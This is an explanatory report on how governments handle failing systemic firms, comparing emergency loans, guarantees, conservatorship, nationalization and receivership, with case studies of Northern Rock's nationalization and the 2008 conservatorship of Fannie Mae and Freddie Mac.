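# Conservatorship and Nationalization of Failing Systemic Firms

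## What a state can do with a failing firm it cannot let close

When a company that many others depend on is about to fail, a government can take control of it instead of letting it close. Any way of gaining such control is called a takeover. In the financial crisis that began in 2007, Britain took over the mortgage lender Northern Rock and later the Royal Bank of Scotland, the United States took over the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, and Belgium and the Netherlands took over the bank Fortis. Japan has since taken over TEPCO, the operator of the Fukushima nuclear plant, and Britain has taken over British Steel. Ministers usually presented their takeovers as temporary, but they often lasted for years. A government facing a dangerous AI developer whose models many customers relied on would have a similar choice, plus the option of switching the models off.

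A systemic firm is one whose sudden closure would badly disrupt many others that depend on it. The official definitions come from banking. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation among the G20 countries, applies the term to institutions whose disorderly failure would significantly disrupt the wider economy because of their size, complexity and links to others. *Guidance to Assess the Systemic Importance of Financial Institutions, Markets and Instruments* (2009), which the Board wrote with the International Monetary Fund and the Bank for International Settlements, gives regulators three criteria: how much of a service the firm provides, how easily others could provide the same service, and how closely the firm is tied to the rest of the system. It adds that no numerical threshold is enough to identify a systemic firm, because a firm's importance changes with the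 state of the economy. A bank that could close with little disruption in a calm year may be impossible to close in a panic. The criteria also apply to industry. Even a small power company is hard to close if its customers have no other supplier.

Being systemic also affects how a firm behaves before it gets into trouble. If everyone expects a rescue, the firm's owners can take risks and leave others with part of the losses. The Bank for International Settlements' *Global systemically important banks* gives this problem as a reason for treating such banks separately.

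### Owing too much and running out of cash

A firm is insolvent when it owes more than it owns. It is illiquid when it cannot pay the bills due today, even if its assets are worth more than its debts. Either condition counts as failure under the UK Treasury's *Banking Act 2009 Special Resolution Regime Code of Practice* (2025), the official guide to British law on failing banks. An illiquid firm needs a loan, but an insolvent one needs somebody to absorb a loss.

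A bank that runs short of cash can become insolvent within days. Paul Tucker, a former Bank of England official, explains how in a report for the Swiss finance ministry, *Regimes for Lender of Last Resort Assistance to Illiquid Monetary Institutions* (2023). A bank makes loans that last for years, using money that depositors can withdraw at any time. It pays depositors in the order they ask, so even a depositor who thinks the bank is sound has a reason to withdraw if she expects others to. The bank then has to sell loans quickly, at a discount.

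Suppose a bank has assets of 100, debts of 97 and equity of 3, which is what would remain for shareholders after the bank paid its debts. Depositors withdraw 20, the bank has no spare cash, and buyers offer only 85 for every 100 of loans. To raise 20, the bank must sell loans worth about 23.5. It loses about 3.5 on the sale, which is more than its equity. The withdrawals have made a solvent bank insolvent within a day, so the depositors who withdrew were right to do so.

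It is hard to tell from outside whether a failing bank is insolvent or only short of cash. The economist Karl Whelan points out in his lecture notes *Liquidity and Solvency* (2025) that a bank can be insolvent while its published accounts still show positive equity, because outsiders cannot easily judge how many borrowers will repay. Credit Suisse seems to have been the reverse case. Tucker writes that the bank was comfortably solvent on its published numbers in March 2023, yet customers withdrew deposits until it faced a full liquidity crisis and the Swiss authorities arranged its sale to UBS. UBS soon gave up the government's promise to cover certain losses, which Tucker reads as only a hint that it had found no hidden shortfall in the accounts.

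### From an emergency loan to closure

The mildest measure is an emergency loan. A central bank lends cash for a short time against collateral, meaning assets it may keep if the borrower defaults. The firm's managers stay in charge, shareholders keep their shares, creditors get their money on time and the business carries on. In *Bagehot and the Lender of Last Resort* (2023), Brad Jones of the Reserve Bank of Australia traces the terms of such loans to the journalist Walter Bagehot. In 1873 Bagehot advised central banks to lend quickly and without limit in a panic, but only to solvent firms, against sound collateral, and at an interest rate high enough to deter anyone who did not need the money. Jones considers the rule against lending to insolvent firms close to an "iron law". Covering an insolvent firm's losses moves money from some citizens to others, and he thinks that decision belongs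 to elected officials. He also expects that sound firms would stop asking for help if asking made them look insolvent.

With a guarantee, the state promises to pay certain debts if the firm does not. Managers again keep their jobs and shareholders their shares, the firm keeps operating, and the protected creditors lose their reason to run. The state may never have to pay, but it now carries the risk. The US always guarantees bank deposits up to $250,000 per depositor at each bank. After Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank collapsed in March 2023, US authorities extended the guarantee to every deposit at both, as David Carpenter and Michael Contino of the Congressional Research Service recount in *Financial Institution Insolvency and the Federal Response to the Regional Bank Failures* (2023). Regulators had already closed the two banks, so the guarantee protected depositors but not shareholders.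 A government can likewise combine a guarantee with any of the harsher measures.

A state can also take a minority stake by buying new shares that carry less than half of the votes. The money adds to the firm's equity, which makes creditors safer. The old shareholders own a smaller fraction of the firm but keep their majority, and the board they chose still runs it, subject to any conditions the government attached to the purchase.

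Conservatorship goes further by having a public official take legal control of the firm and run it to restore and preserve it, while the old shareholders keep their shares. The Congressional Research Service's *Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac in Conservatorship* (2019) compares it to bankruptcy reorganization, in which an ordinary American company keeps operating while it sorts out its debts. The Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA), which regulates the two mortgage companies, described the arrangement in *Questions and Answers on Conservatorship* (2008), a day after it took control of them. The conservator takes over the powers of the directors, officers and shareholders, then hands daily operations back to the managers. The shares still trade, and the company stays in business and pays its debts as usual. Conservatorship by itself brings in no money, however. In its *History of Fannie Mae &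 Freddie Mac Conservatorships*, FHFA credits the US Treasury's financial commitments with keeping both companies out of receivership.

Nationalization transfers all or most of a firm's ownership to the state, which then appoints the board. The old shareholders lose their shares, with or without compensation, though they may keep a small stake if the state takes less than the whole firm. Creditors can usually expect payment, and the business stays open. Under the UK Treasury's Code of Practice, the Treasury may nationalize a bank only as a last resort, after shareholders and creditors have absorbed losses equal to at least 8% of the bank's liabilities. The Treasury may take a hands-on role at first and should step back once the bank is stable. It intends to return the business to private owners "as soon as commercial and financial circumstances allow", but sets no date.

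Receivership is legal control of a failed firm to wind it up, sell its parts and pay its creditors in order of rank. The receiver displaces the managers and shareholders, and shareholders get only what remains after all creditors are paid, which is normally nothing. The business can still continue after the firm closes. California's regulator closed Silicon Valley Bank on Friday 10 March 2023. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures American deposits and acted as receiver, moved the deposits and nearly all the assets into a temporary "bridge bank" that opened the following Monday. About two weeks later, the FDIC sold the deposits and much of the loan book to another bank, First-Citizens. Carpenter and Contino report that the FDIC put the cost to its insurance fund at $20 billion. In Britain, a bridge bank may last two years, though the Bank of England can extend the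 period.

Liquidation ends both the firm and its business. A liquidator sells the assets and pays creditors in order of rank, with shareholders last. An industry-funded scheme pays most insured depositors of a British bank within seven days. This kind of insolvency is the default for a failing British bank, and the authorities may use stronger powers only where the public interest requires it, as it very often does with a systemic firm.

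### Who bears a loss of six

The bank in the earlier example had assets of 100, debts of 97 and equity of 3. If no one runs but borrowers default and the bank loses 6, it has assets of 94 against debts of 97. The shareholders lose their 3, and someone else must bear the remaining loss of 3.

In a liquidation, the creditors bear the loss. If the assets fetch their full 94, creditors recover about 97% of what the bank owes them, and their rank determines how they share the loss. If 80 of the debt is deposits and 17 is bonds that rank below them, the depositors lose nothing and the bondholders lose 3 of their 17. A hurried sale at a 10% discount brings in only 84.6, which raises the creditors' loss from 3 to 12.4. Most of that loss comes from the sale rather than the bad loans. The bank's balance sheet also doesn't include the harm to other firms, which is what made the bank systemic.

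Suppose a conservator takes charge and the treasury pays in 6. Assets return to 100, equity returns to 3, and creditors can expect their 97 in full. In exchange, the treasury receives senior preferred stock, which the bank must pay before all other shares, with a claim of 6. Equity covers only 3 of that claim, so nothing is left for the old shares, though they still exist. If the bank then earns 3, equity covers the treasury's full claim. Any further earnings belong to the old shareholders, unless dividends or other terms of the treasury's shares direct the money to the state.

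If the government nationalizes the bank without compensating shareholders and puts in the same 6, creditors again lose nothing. The state has paid 6 for a bank with equity of 3, so it too is 3 short. It breaks even once the bank has earned 3, and it keeps all later gains.

| | Old shareholders | Creditors | State | Who gains if the bank recovers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liquidation at full value | lose 3 | lose 3 | pays nothing | no one; the bank is gone |
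| Liquidation at a 10% discount | lose 3 | lose 12.4 | pays nothing | no one; buyers got the assets cheaply |
| Conservatorship with public money | lose 3, perhaps not for good | lose nothing | pays 6, is 3 short | the state first, then the old shareholders |
| Nationalization without compensation | lose 3 for good | lose nothing | pays 6, is 3 short | the state alone |

Conservatorship and nationalization divide the loss in the same way on the day of the rescue. In conservatorship, unlike nationalization, the old shareholders keep a claim on any recovery, which they can wait for and sue over.

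Both rescues also spare the creditors, who had lent at their own risk. Britain's 8% condition, which did not exist in 2008, addresses this. Eight per cent of 97 is about 7.8, more than the whole loss. Shareholders would bear 3 of that 7.8 and creditors about 4.8, partly by taking shares in place of debt. The bank would then have equity of roughly 1.8, and the state could restore it to 3 by adding 1.2.

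### The duty to preserve and the duty to end

A conservator and a receiver have much the same control over a firm but use it for different purposes. In either role, as Carpenter and Contino explain, the FDIC has all the powers of a bank's shareholders, directors and officers. A conservator must make the firm sound and solvent, carry on its business and preserve its assets, while a receiver must liquidate the firm and sell its assets.

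A conservator cannot close a firm, even after concluding that it should not exist. FHFA said in 2008 that it could not liquidate the mortgage companies as conservator, and that its director would have to place them in receivership instead. American bank regulators have mostly avoided using conservatorship to preserve banks. Carpenter and Contino cite a count of only two banks resolved in conservatorship between 1934 and 2005, and the FDIC more often uses conservatorship to gain time before a receivership.

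A conservator's tasks can also conflict, as the Congressional Research Service's *Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac in Conservatorship* (2016) describes. A company that had only broken a rule could comply and leave conservatorship quickly. If the problem were deeper, quickly returning Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac to their shareholders might conflict with the companies' legal duty to support the mortgage market. FHFA gave no end date in 2008, and in June 2026 it still described both companies as in conservatorship.

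Neither a conservator's duty nor a receiver's addresses the possibility that the firm's activity is itself harmful. A conservator continues the activity, and a receiver may sell it to a buyer who continues it.

### Owning, directing and changing a firm

A takeover can change who owns a firm, who directs it or what it does, and each can change without the others. Conservatorship puts a public official in charge but leaves the shares with their existing owners. Nationalization transfers the shares to the state, but the firm's direction may change very little if the government keeps the managers and deals with them at arm's length. In either case, the firm's work can continue as before. When Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac entered conservatorship in 2008, FHFA encouraged their employees to carry on with their jobs without interruption. A state can also intervene without taking ownership. Britain's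 bank supervisor, the Prudential Regulation Authority, can order a bank to carry out its recovery plan and can remove unfit directors.

Under British rules, the causes of a bank's failure may get less attention after nationalization than after another kind of rescue. When the Bank of England rescues a bank by cancelling its debts or turning them into shares, and the bank stays open, its managers or an administrator must write a plan that assesses why it failed. The plan may include withdrawing from some activities. For a nationalized bank, the UK Treasury's Code of Practice lists a commercial strategy, a funding plan with arrangements for repaying public money, a risk strategy, and compliance with competition and regulatory rules. It does not list an assessment of why the bank failed, though nothing prevents the Treasury from demanding one.

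The announcement of a takeover settles little, and the later record matters more. That record shows how what the government announced compares with what it then did, such as buying shares, replacing the board, putting in money or stopping the lending. It also shows when the government left, meaning the day it gave up control or sold its last share, and whether the activity that caused the trouble stopped, shrank, passed to another owner or went on much as before.

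## Northern Rock, 2007 to 2021

The British government nationalized Northern Rock in February 2008. It sold the working bank to a private buyer after just under four years but kept the old mortgages for about thirteen.

### Long mortgages and short borrowing

Northern Rock began in Newcastle in 1965 as a building society, a mortgage lender owned by its customers, and became a bank listed on the stock exchange in 1997. By 2007 it was Britain's fifth-largest mortgage lender, with assets of more than £100 billion. It grew by offering cheap mortgages, according to *The nationalisation of Northern Rock* (2009) by the National Audit Office, which audits British public spending. That left a thin margin between what it paid for funding and what it charged borrowers.

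Northern Rock got more than 70% of its money from financial markets rather than from savers, compared with about 50% for British banks overall. Other banks lent to it for up to a year or two. It also securitized mortgages. About every three months, it sold a batch to a separate company, which paid for them by selling bonds to investors. Because a mortgage can run for decades, the bank constantly had to take out new loans to repay old ones and find new investors to fund more mortgages.

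In August 2007 bad debts on American mortgages frightened investors, and banks began to hoard cash. Northern Rock had planned to sell about £4 billion of mortgages that autumn, but the firm that was to underwrite the deal withdrew. On 13 August the bank warned its regulator, the Financial Services Authority (FSA), that it was running short of cash.

### The run and the guarantees

On the evening of 13 September the BBC reported that Northern Rock was to receive emergency support. The Treasury confirmed a Bank of England loan the next morning, and queues formed outside the branches. Over four days customers withdrew £4.6 billion, a fifth of savers' deposits, and the share price fell from 639 pence to 282. On 17 September the Chancellor of the Exchequer, Alistair Darling, promised to guarantee all existing deposits. The queues went away, but customers took out another £4.4 billion by the end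 of the month.

The state's commitment grew in steps. Within days the Treasury extended the guarantee to much of the bank's market borrowing. By early October the bank had almost run out of high-quality assets to pledge, so the Bank of England agreed to lend against all of Northern Rock's assets, and the Treasury promised to cover any loss. The Bank of England followed Bagehot's advice to charge a high rate, so Northern Rock was paying more for the loan than it earned on many of its mortgages. This reduced its capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses. The authorities let it defer the extra interest for five years. In *SRM Global Master Fund Lp & Ors, R. (On the Applications of)* (2009), the first ruling on the shareholders' later claim, the High Court of Justice put public support at about £27 billion of loans and £29 billion of guarantees at the end of 2007.

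The old board still ran the bank. It cut new lending from about 1,000 loans a day to fewer than 200, but kept selling its riskiest product, the "Together" mortgage. This let a customer borrow up to 125% of a home's value, with the last 30% unsecured. Between September 2007 and February 2008 the bank made £1.8 billion of these loans, though it had promised about £1 billion of that before the crisis. The Treasury thought some new lending was necessary to keep the business viable for a buyer. At the end of 2008 Together loans made up about 30% of the mortgage book and 75% of repossessions.

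### Five months looking for a buyer

The Treasury had considered closing the bank in September 2007. British law then had no special procedure for a failed bank. In an ordinary administration, where an outsider runs a company for its creditors, savers would have waited months for their money. Goldman Sachs, the Treasury's financial adviser, put the possible public loss at £2 billion to £10 billion. An orderly wind-down looked cheaper, with a loss between nothing and £2.5 billion. But Northern Rock closed accounts by hand, and an automated system was not ready until January. Its managers thought that repaying everyone by hand would take 10 to 12 weeks, with mistakes in up to a quarter of cases. The Treasury feared that customers who knew the bank was closing would start another run.

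Officials began drafting a law to nationalize the bank in September, but ministers wanted a private buyer. The British bank Lloyds TSB was interested if the Bank of England would stand ready to lend it £20 billion to £30 billion over two years at the ordinary rate. The authorities refused because such a loan would have subsidized one bidder. They then left the search to Northern Rock's board, which ran the sale for several months while the state carried most of the risk. Lawyers had advised the Treasury to keep out of the directors' decisions, and the Treasury feared that third parties could sue it as a "shadow director" if the company failed.

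In November, press reports about the bidding for Northern Rock set off a second run, and depositors withdrew more than £1 billion in a week. To stop the run, the board announced that it would pursue an offer from a consortium led by Virgin. The offer was not binding, and Virgin could not raise the money. In January 2008 the Treasury offered to guarantee bonds worth up to £27 billion to help a buyer. This drew two bids, from Virgin and from Northern Rock's own managers. Under European Union rules on state aid, Britain had only until 17 March to submit a plan for the bank.

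Goldman Sachs compared the bids with public ownership under three assumptions about the economy. The figures below, from the National Audit Office, are its estimates of the net public subsidy in billions of pounds.

| | Virgin | Northern Rock's managers | Public ownership |
|---|---|---|---|
| House prices hold steady | 2.13 | 1.80 | 0.45 |
| House prices fall 5% | 2.21 | 1.92 | 1.27 |
| Recession like the early 1990s | 2.80 | 2.33 | 2.56 |

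Public ownership was the cheapest choice in the first two cases but not in a recession. The middle estimate depended on selling the bank after three years for about £1.2 billion. Goldman Sachs expected a sale in a recession to bring in only £0.14 billion. The auditors could not check the calculations because Goldman Sachs refused to share them. They still considered public ownership a sound choice, since either private deal might have collapsed before completion. They were more critical of the Treasury for never commissioning its own check of the bank's loans.

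On 17 February Darling told Parliament that the government would take Northern Rock into "a period of temporary public ownership". He expected the bank to repay its loans in full, with interest, and to return to the private sector "as financial markets stabilise", but he gave no date for the return. The Banking (Special Provisions) Act 2008 became law on 21 February, and the Treasury took the shares the next day. The Act let the Treasury take over any British deposit-taker if it thought this desirable to remove a serious threat to financial stability, or to protect the public interest where it had already given the firm support.

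In *Committee publishes findings on the creation and sale of Northern Rock plc* (2012), Margaret Hodge, chair of Parliament's Public Accounts Committee, said that the Treasury lacked the right skills and that its delay made a loss hard to avoid. Parliament passed the Act in a few days once ministers wanted it, which supports her criticism of the delay. An earlier takeover could also have stopped the Together lending sooner. But most of the bad mortgages dated from before the run, so the state would have inherited them whenever it stepped in.

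### Valuing the shares as if help had stopped

The Treasury owed the old shareholders whatever an independent valuer decided their shares had been worth immediately before the transfer. Under the Act, the valuer had to assume that the Bank of England and the Treasury had withdrawn all their support and would provide no more, apart from the Bank's ordinary market lending. A Treasury order of March 2008 also required him to treat Northern Rock as unable to continue in business and already in administration.

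On those assumptions, the bank would have had to repay more than £20 billion at once, without the cash to do so or the ability to borrow it in the markets. Its savers would have lost their guarantee. An administrator would have had to sell mortgages when few investors wanted them, and even a modest discount could have wiped out the bank's equity. In December 2009 the valuer, Andrew Caldwell of the accountants BDO Stoy Hayward, wrote to shareholders that his provisional valuation was zero.

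The stock market valued the company at about £379 million, or 90 pence a share, just before nationalization. That price is poor evidence of what the shares were worth without help, because buyers knew the bank was receiving it.

Two investment funds, SRM and RAB, went to court alongside a group of small shareholders. The funds had built up nearly 20% of the company, all of it after the Bank of England's loan became public. SRM bought 5.3 million shares in February 2008, although the Treasury had announced the no-support rule on 21 January. The roughly 150,000 small shareholders, by contrast, included savers who had received shares when the building society became a bank, and employees who had received them through staff schemes.

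The shareholders accepted that the state could nationalize the bank but argued that the valuation rule violated their right to property under the European Convention on Human Rights. Northern Rock's assets exceeded its debts on its own balance sheet, and the state had charged fees and a punitive interest rate for its help. The state also expected to recover its loans and sell the bank at a profit. The shareholders said that someone who rescues another person's perishable goods deserves a reward but not the goods themselves. They blamed regulators for part of the trouble and complained that, a year later, shareholders in the Royal Bank of Scotland had been allowed to keep something.

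The High Court rejected the claim in February 2009. The judges said that without public money, Northern Rock could not have paid its debts as they fell due and would have had to stop trading. That made it insolvent under ordinary company law, even though it counted as solvent in banking terms. The judges blamed the bank's managers rather than a lack of regulation.

The Court of Appeal agreed in July, holding that the loans had served the banking system as a whole and that the valuation rule left shareholders as they would have been without the loans. According to Maitland Chambers' *SRM Global Master Fund LP v Treasury Commisioners (2009)* (2009), a case note from the chambers of one of SRM's barristers, the court also found that regulators owed the shareholders no duty. The Supreme Court refused to hear a further appeal.

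The shareholders then took their case to the European Court of Human Rights, which unanimously declared it inadmissible in *Grainger and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2012). The judges accepted that a state can take property without payment only in exceptional circumstances. But they gave governments wide latitude in a financial crisis, and asked only whether the British rule was "manifestly without reasonable foundation". They thought it reasonable to deny shareholders the value created by the government's loans, because the government had never been obliged to lend to Northern Rock and paying for that value would have encouraged the owners of other banks to rely on a rescue.

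The judges also said that the rule did not dictate a value of zero, since the valuer could still count the bank's assets. That was true on paper, but the outcome was easy to foresee, since the Treasury had already expected shareholders to lose everything when it considered administration in autumn 2007. The argument about encouraging other banks is stronger, particularly against funds that bought during the rescue. It is harder to apply to an employee who had held a few shares for years, though anyone who owns shares accepts that a company may fail. The judges treated both groups alike. Dennis Grainger, the small shareholder whose name is on the case, reported in *Dennis Grainger update on Northern Rock Small Shareholder Compensation Fight* (2017) that the campaign for compensation was still going nine years after the takeover.

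### From shrinking the bank to lending more

In March 2008 the Treasury approved the state's first plan for Northern Rock, which was to shrink the bank and recover the public loan. Assets would fall from £109 billion in 2007 to £51 billion in 2011, and new lending from £30 billion a year to about £5 billion. The bank would repay the Bank of England by mid-2010 and operate without guarantees by the end of 2011. After that it would grow modestly until the government could sell it. A new executive chairman, Ron Sandler, ran the bank at arm's length from ministers.

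To raise cash, the bank encouraged customers whose fixed-rate deals were ending to take their mortgages elsewhere. By December 2008 it had repaid £11.3 billion, £3 billion more than planned. But the customers who could switch lenders tended to be safer, so the remaining loans were worse on average. The plan had also assumed house prices would fall by only 5%. Northern Rock lost £585 million in the first half of 2008, more than even the plan's recession case, and £1.4 billion over the full year.

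Savers returned to Northern Rock during the banking panic of autumn 2008 because a state-owned bank looked like the safest place for their money. The bank had agreed to hold no more than 1.5% of British retail deposits so that it would not exploit its public backing, and it had to close popular savings accounts to stay within the limit.

In July 2008 the bank asked the Treasury for £3 billion of new capital. The FSA later calculated that the bank would need £4.5 billion to £6 billion to continue in its existing form. The National Audit Office's *The creation and sale of Northern Rock plc* (2012) describes the two cheaper options the Treasury considered. It could sell the deposits and branches to another bank and run off the mortgages, at an estimated cost of £1.7 billion, or split Northern Rock into a small working bank and a run-off company, for £1.8 billion.

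Ministers chose the split because mortgage lending across Britain was collapsing and they wanted a bank that would lend. In February 2009 the government dropped the policy of shrinking Northern Rock and announced up to £14 billion of new mortgages over two years. This conflicted with the takeover's original purpose of recovering public money, because money that went into new mortgages could not repay the old loan.

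The new bank made £9.1 billion of mortgages in 2010 and 2011, well short of the £15 billion target in its October 2009 plan. After repayments by its own customers, its net lending was £3.7 billion, or 22% of all net mortgage lending in Britain. But borrowers in the run-off company were also repaying their loans, so the two halves of Northern Rock together withdrew £5.6 billion from the mortgage market.

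### The bank for sale and the loans left behind

The split took effect on 1 January 2010. The new bank, Northern Rock plc, received all the savers' deposits, the best mortgages and a large amount of cash. The rest stayed in the old company, renamed Northern Rock (Asset Management), or NRAM.

| | Northern Rock plc | NRAM |
|---|---|---|
| Main holdings at the split | £10 billion of mortgages, £11 billion of cash | £54 billion of mortgages |
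| Main debts | £21 billion to savers | £23 billion to the Treasury, plus bonds and other debts |
| New lending | £9.1 billion in two years | none |
| Result for 2010 and 2011 | £248 million fall in value | £1 billion underlying profit |
| Left state hands | 1 January 2012 | 2021 |

The split reduced the capital required because a company that takes deposits must hold much more of it than one that doesn't. The Treasury had to buy only £1.4 billion of new shares in the working bank. The old mortgages were no safer after the split, and the Treasury, as NRAM's largest lender, would still lose money if too many borrowers defaulted.

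Low interest rates then hurt Northern Rock plc, the supposedly healthy bank, and helped NRAM, which held the rejected loans. Northern Rock plc kept much of its spare cash at the Bank of England, where it earned 0.5% a year, while competition forced it to pay savers more, and it lost money. Low rates made repayments easier for NRAM's borrowers. Fewer of them defaulted than expected, and NRAM made a profit.

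The European Commission had approved the split on condition that Britain sell at least half of Northern Rock plc by the end of 2013. UK Financial Investments, the Treasury's company for managing its bank holdings, decided in 2011 to sell early because it expected further losses. Its adviser approached 52 possible buyers, but only two made offers in the first round. The government sold the bank to Virgin, whose earlier bid it had turned down in 2008.

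Virgin Money paid £747 million in cash for Northern Rock on 1 January 2012. Later payments and a debt instrument it gave the Treasury brought the price to between £863 million and £977 million. Virgin borrowed £253 million for the purchase and repaid it with cash from the bank, which needed less capital once it was part of a larger group. The auditors still thought the price fair, because Virgin paid 80% to 90% of the bank's book value when large British banks were trading at around half of theirs.

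The public lost about £480 million of the £1.4 billion it had put into the shares. About half of the loss built up while the state owned the bank, and the rest came from the sale. UK Financial Investments estimated that waiting until the end of 2013 to sell would have brought in less.

NRAM accounted for most of the rescue. From October 2010 it shared its management with the remains of Bradford & Bingley, another failed mortgage lender, under a state holding company called UK Asset Resolution. In February 2012 UK Financial Investments forecast that the public would get back £46 billion to £48 billion for the £37 billion it had put into Northern Rock as a whole. The forecast included the loss on the sale to Virgin. UK Financial Investments expected the money to take another 10 to 15 years to arrive.

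Whether that counts as a profit depends on what return the public should have earned. The forecast implied a return of 3.5% to 4.5% a year, about what the government paid to borrow the money. The National Audit Office thought a private investor would have wanted 6% for taking the same risk, and at that rate the rescue cost about £2 billion. For example, £100 invested at 4% grows to £148 in ten years, but an investor who wants 6% would pay only about £83 today to receive that £148. These were estimates from 2012, when most of the loans were still outstanding.

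The state could sell the loans instead of waiting for every borrower to repay. According to Public Finance's *Northern Rock asset sale “value for money”, finds auditor* (2016), a group led by the American private equity firm Cerberus bought £13.3 billion of former Northern Rock loans in November 2015. The deal took 18 months and was the British government's largest sale of financial assets up to that time. UK Asset Resolution sold the last loans in 2021, eleven years after the split and nine years after the working bank was sold to Virgin.

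## The seizure of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac in 2008

In September 2008, less than seven months after Britain took the shares of Northern Rock, the United States took control of two much larger mortgage companies, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, but left the shares with their owners. The two companies owned or guaranteed about $5.2 trillion of home loans. The Treasury Secretary called the takeover a "time out", during which Congress would decide what the companies should become, but neither the law nor the Treasury's contracts with the companies set an end date.

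### Buying mortgages and guaranteeing them

Congress created both companies to keep money flowing into home loans, but they had private shareholders and worked for profit. They buy mortgages from banks rather than lending to households, and the banks use the money to lend again. Each company pools the loans and sells investors securities that pass on the borrowers' payments. If a borrower stops paying, the company pays the investors itself. In return, it receives a guarantee fee out of the borrower's monthly interest.

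The companies' second business was borrowing money to hold mortgages and mortgage securities for their own profit. By 2007 they guaranteed $3.4 trillion of securities in other investors' hands and held another $1.1 trillion of mortgage assets. The two businesses together covered 40% of American home mortgage debt, up from 7% in 1981, according to *The Rescue of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac*, a paper by four Federal Reserve economists (Frame, Fuster and colleagues, 2015).

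The law let Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac operate with very little capital. They needed $2.50 of shareholders' money for every $100 of assets on their books, and only 45 cents for every $100 of guarantees. If 2% of borrowers default and selling their houses recovers 70% of what they owe, the guarantor loses 60 cents on every $100 it guarantees. That is more than its required capital, though its fees cover some of the loss.

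Investors still lent cheaply to the companies because they believed the government would not let the companies fail. The securities carried an explicit statement that they were not obligations of the US government. But the companies had federal charters and a line of credit at the Treasury, and the government had twice helped troubled companies of this kind. Frame and colleagues cite estimates that the companies borrowed at rates 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points lower than their own finances justified. Households got part of the benefit through lower mortgage rates.

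The regulator could do little about the companies' thin capital because Congress had set the minimum by law in 1992 and controlled the regulator's annual budget. Congress also wanted the companies to finance more loans to poorer households, which made their growth easier to defend politically. Between 2003 and 2007, the share of Fannie Mae's new loans that covered at least 90% of the home's value rose from 7% to 16%. Both companies also bought securities that investment banks had built from riskier mortgages, and by the end of 2007 they held more than $300 billion of securities that neither had guaranteed.

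When the private market for mortgage securities froze in the summer of 2007, the government relied on Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac to keep credit flowing. In early 2008 Congress let them buy larger loans, and their regulator lifted the caps on their portfolios and reduced the extra capital it had demanded after accounting scandals at both companies. In the year to June 2008, the two companies added more than $600 billion of mortgage risk and lost $14.2 billion.

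| | Fannie Mae | Freddie Mac |
|---|---|---|
| Assets | 885.9 | 879.0 |
| Guarantees not on the balance sheet | 2,289.9 | 1,409.9 |
| Debt due within a year | 240.2 | 326.3 |
| Equity as published | 41.2 | 12.9 |
| Equity without deferred tax assets | 20.6 | −5.5 |

Deferred tax assets are credits against the tax on future profits, so they are worth little to a company that expects to keep losing money. Excluding these assets, Freddie Mac was already insolvent. Yet both companies met the legal minimum for capital, and on 10 July their regulator declared them adequately capitalized.

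### The Act of July 2008

On 13 July the Treasury Secretary, Henry Paulson, proposed that Congress let him invest unlimited amounts in the companies. He hoped that having this power would make using it unnecessary, and told senators that someone known to have a bazooka in his pocket may not have to take it out. Congress granted the power only until the end of 2009, in the Housing and Economic Recovery Act, which became law on 30 July.

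The Act replaced the old regulator with FHFA. The old regulator had been able to appoint a conservator since 1992, but it had no money to support a conservatorship and no power to put either company into receivership. FHFA could appoint a conservator or a receiver, and the Treasury could supply the money.

*Authority over critically undercapitalized regulated entities*, the current section of the U.S. Code, lets FHFA's director appoint the agency as conservator or receiver on any of twelve grounds. These include a company having assets worth less than its debts, being likely to run out of money to pay creditors, and being in an unsafe condition to do business. The consent of the company's board is also enough, and directors who consent in good faith are not liable to shareholders for it. In September 2008 the boards of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac consented, which avoided an argument over whether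 companies with positive equity in their accounts had failed.

As conservator, FHFA can sell a company's assets without anyone's approval. No other government agency may direct it, and courts may not restrain it except in the few cases the Act allows. One exception lets the company sue within 30 days to have the conservator removed.

The Act is less clear about what the conservator owes the company. It provides only that FHFA "may" take the steps needed to restore the company and preserve its assets, and it sets no deadline. FHFA's first director, James Lockhart, treated preservation as a duty, and in 2009 he called conserving the companies' assets the agency's top goal. *The Conservatorship of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac*, a Cato working paper from more than six years into the takeover, goes further, arguing that FHFA had to either restore the companies or put them into receivership, and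 was breaking the law by doing neither. This reading fits the traditional purpose of conservatorship, but the word "may" and the missing deadline make it hard to find a firm obligation in the text.

FHFA must appoint a receiver if it determines that a company's debts have exceeded its assets for 60 days, or that the company has generally failed to pay its debts for 60 days. Once a company's capital is critically low, the director must check both conditions at least every 30 days. A conservator without outside money could therefore lose control over when receivership begins, because two months of negative equity would trigger it.

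Even receivership would not have ended Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac as institutions. The receiver must create a temporary successor, which immediately inherits the old company's charter. The Act forbids the receiver to revoke that charter, which only Congress can do. The old shareholders would have lost their claim on the charter, and some of the assets and debts could have stayed with the old company, but a successor with the same legal privileges would have continued the business.

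Unlike conservatorship, receivership had a timetable. FHFA must wind up the successor company's affairs within two years, with up to three one-year extensions, unless it has sold at least 80% of the shares by then. Frame and colleagues read this as a duty to sell the new company within five years. Under another clause, FHFA has no general duty to sell the shares, so the deadline may have been less firm than it looked.

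### The weekend of 6 and 7 September

Over the summer, the Treasury and the regulators examined the companies' books with the investment bank Morgan Stanley. Both boards consented to conservatorship on Saturday 6 September, and Lockhart and Paulson announced it on Sunday morning. Lockhart (2008) said in *Statement of FHFA Director James B. Lockhart* that FHFA would operate the companies "until they are stabilized". He described conservatorship as a process meant to return a troubled institution to normal business.

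Paulson said that the companies could not continue in their current form, because they tried to serve both shareholders and a public mission, and that only Congress could resolve the conflict. He explained in *Statement by Secretary Henry M. Paulson, Jr* that the time out was for policymakers to "decide their future role and structure". On Lockhart's account, FHFA could release the companies when they recovered, but on Paulson's they would also need a new law, which neither he nor FHFA could make Congress pass.

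Paulson expected pressure to build on Congress because the Treasury's emergency powers would expire at the end of 2009, the companies' portfolios would begin to shrink, and the companies would start paying a fee for public support. But nothing would happen to the companies if Congress did not act by then, since the Treasury had already promised them money for an indefinite period.

FHFA replaced both chief executives, halted all lobbying and saved more than $2 billion a year by stopping dividends to existing shareholders. Lockhart and Paulson blamed the companies' structure rather than their managers.

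From Monday the companies could expand their guarantees without limit and buy about $20 billion of securities a month to replace those in their portfolios. FHFA also suspended the usual penalties for having too little capital while the conservatorships lasted. The government wanted the companies to take on more mortgages, despite the mortgage losses that had brought them down, because private lenders were retreating.

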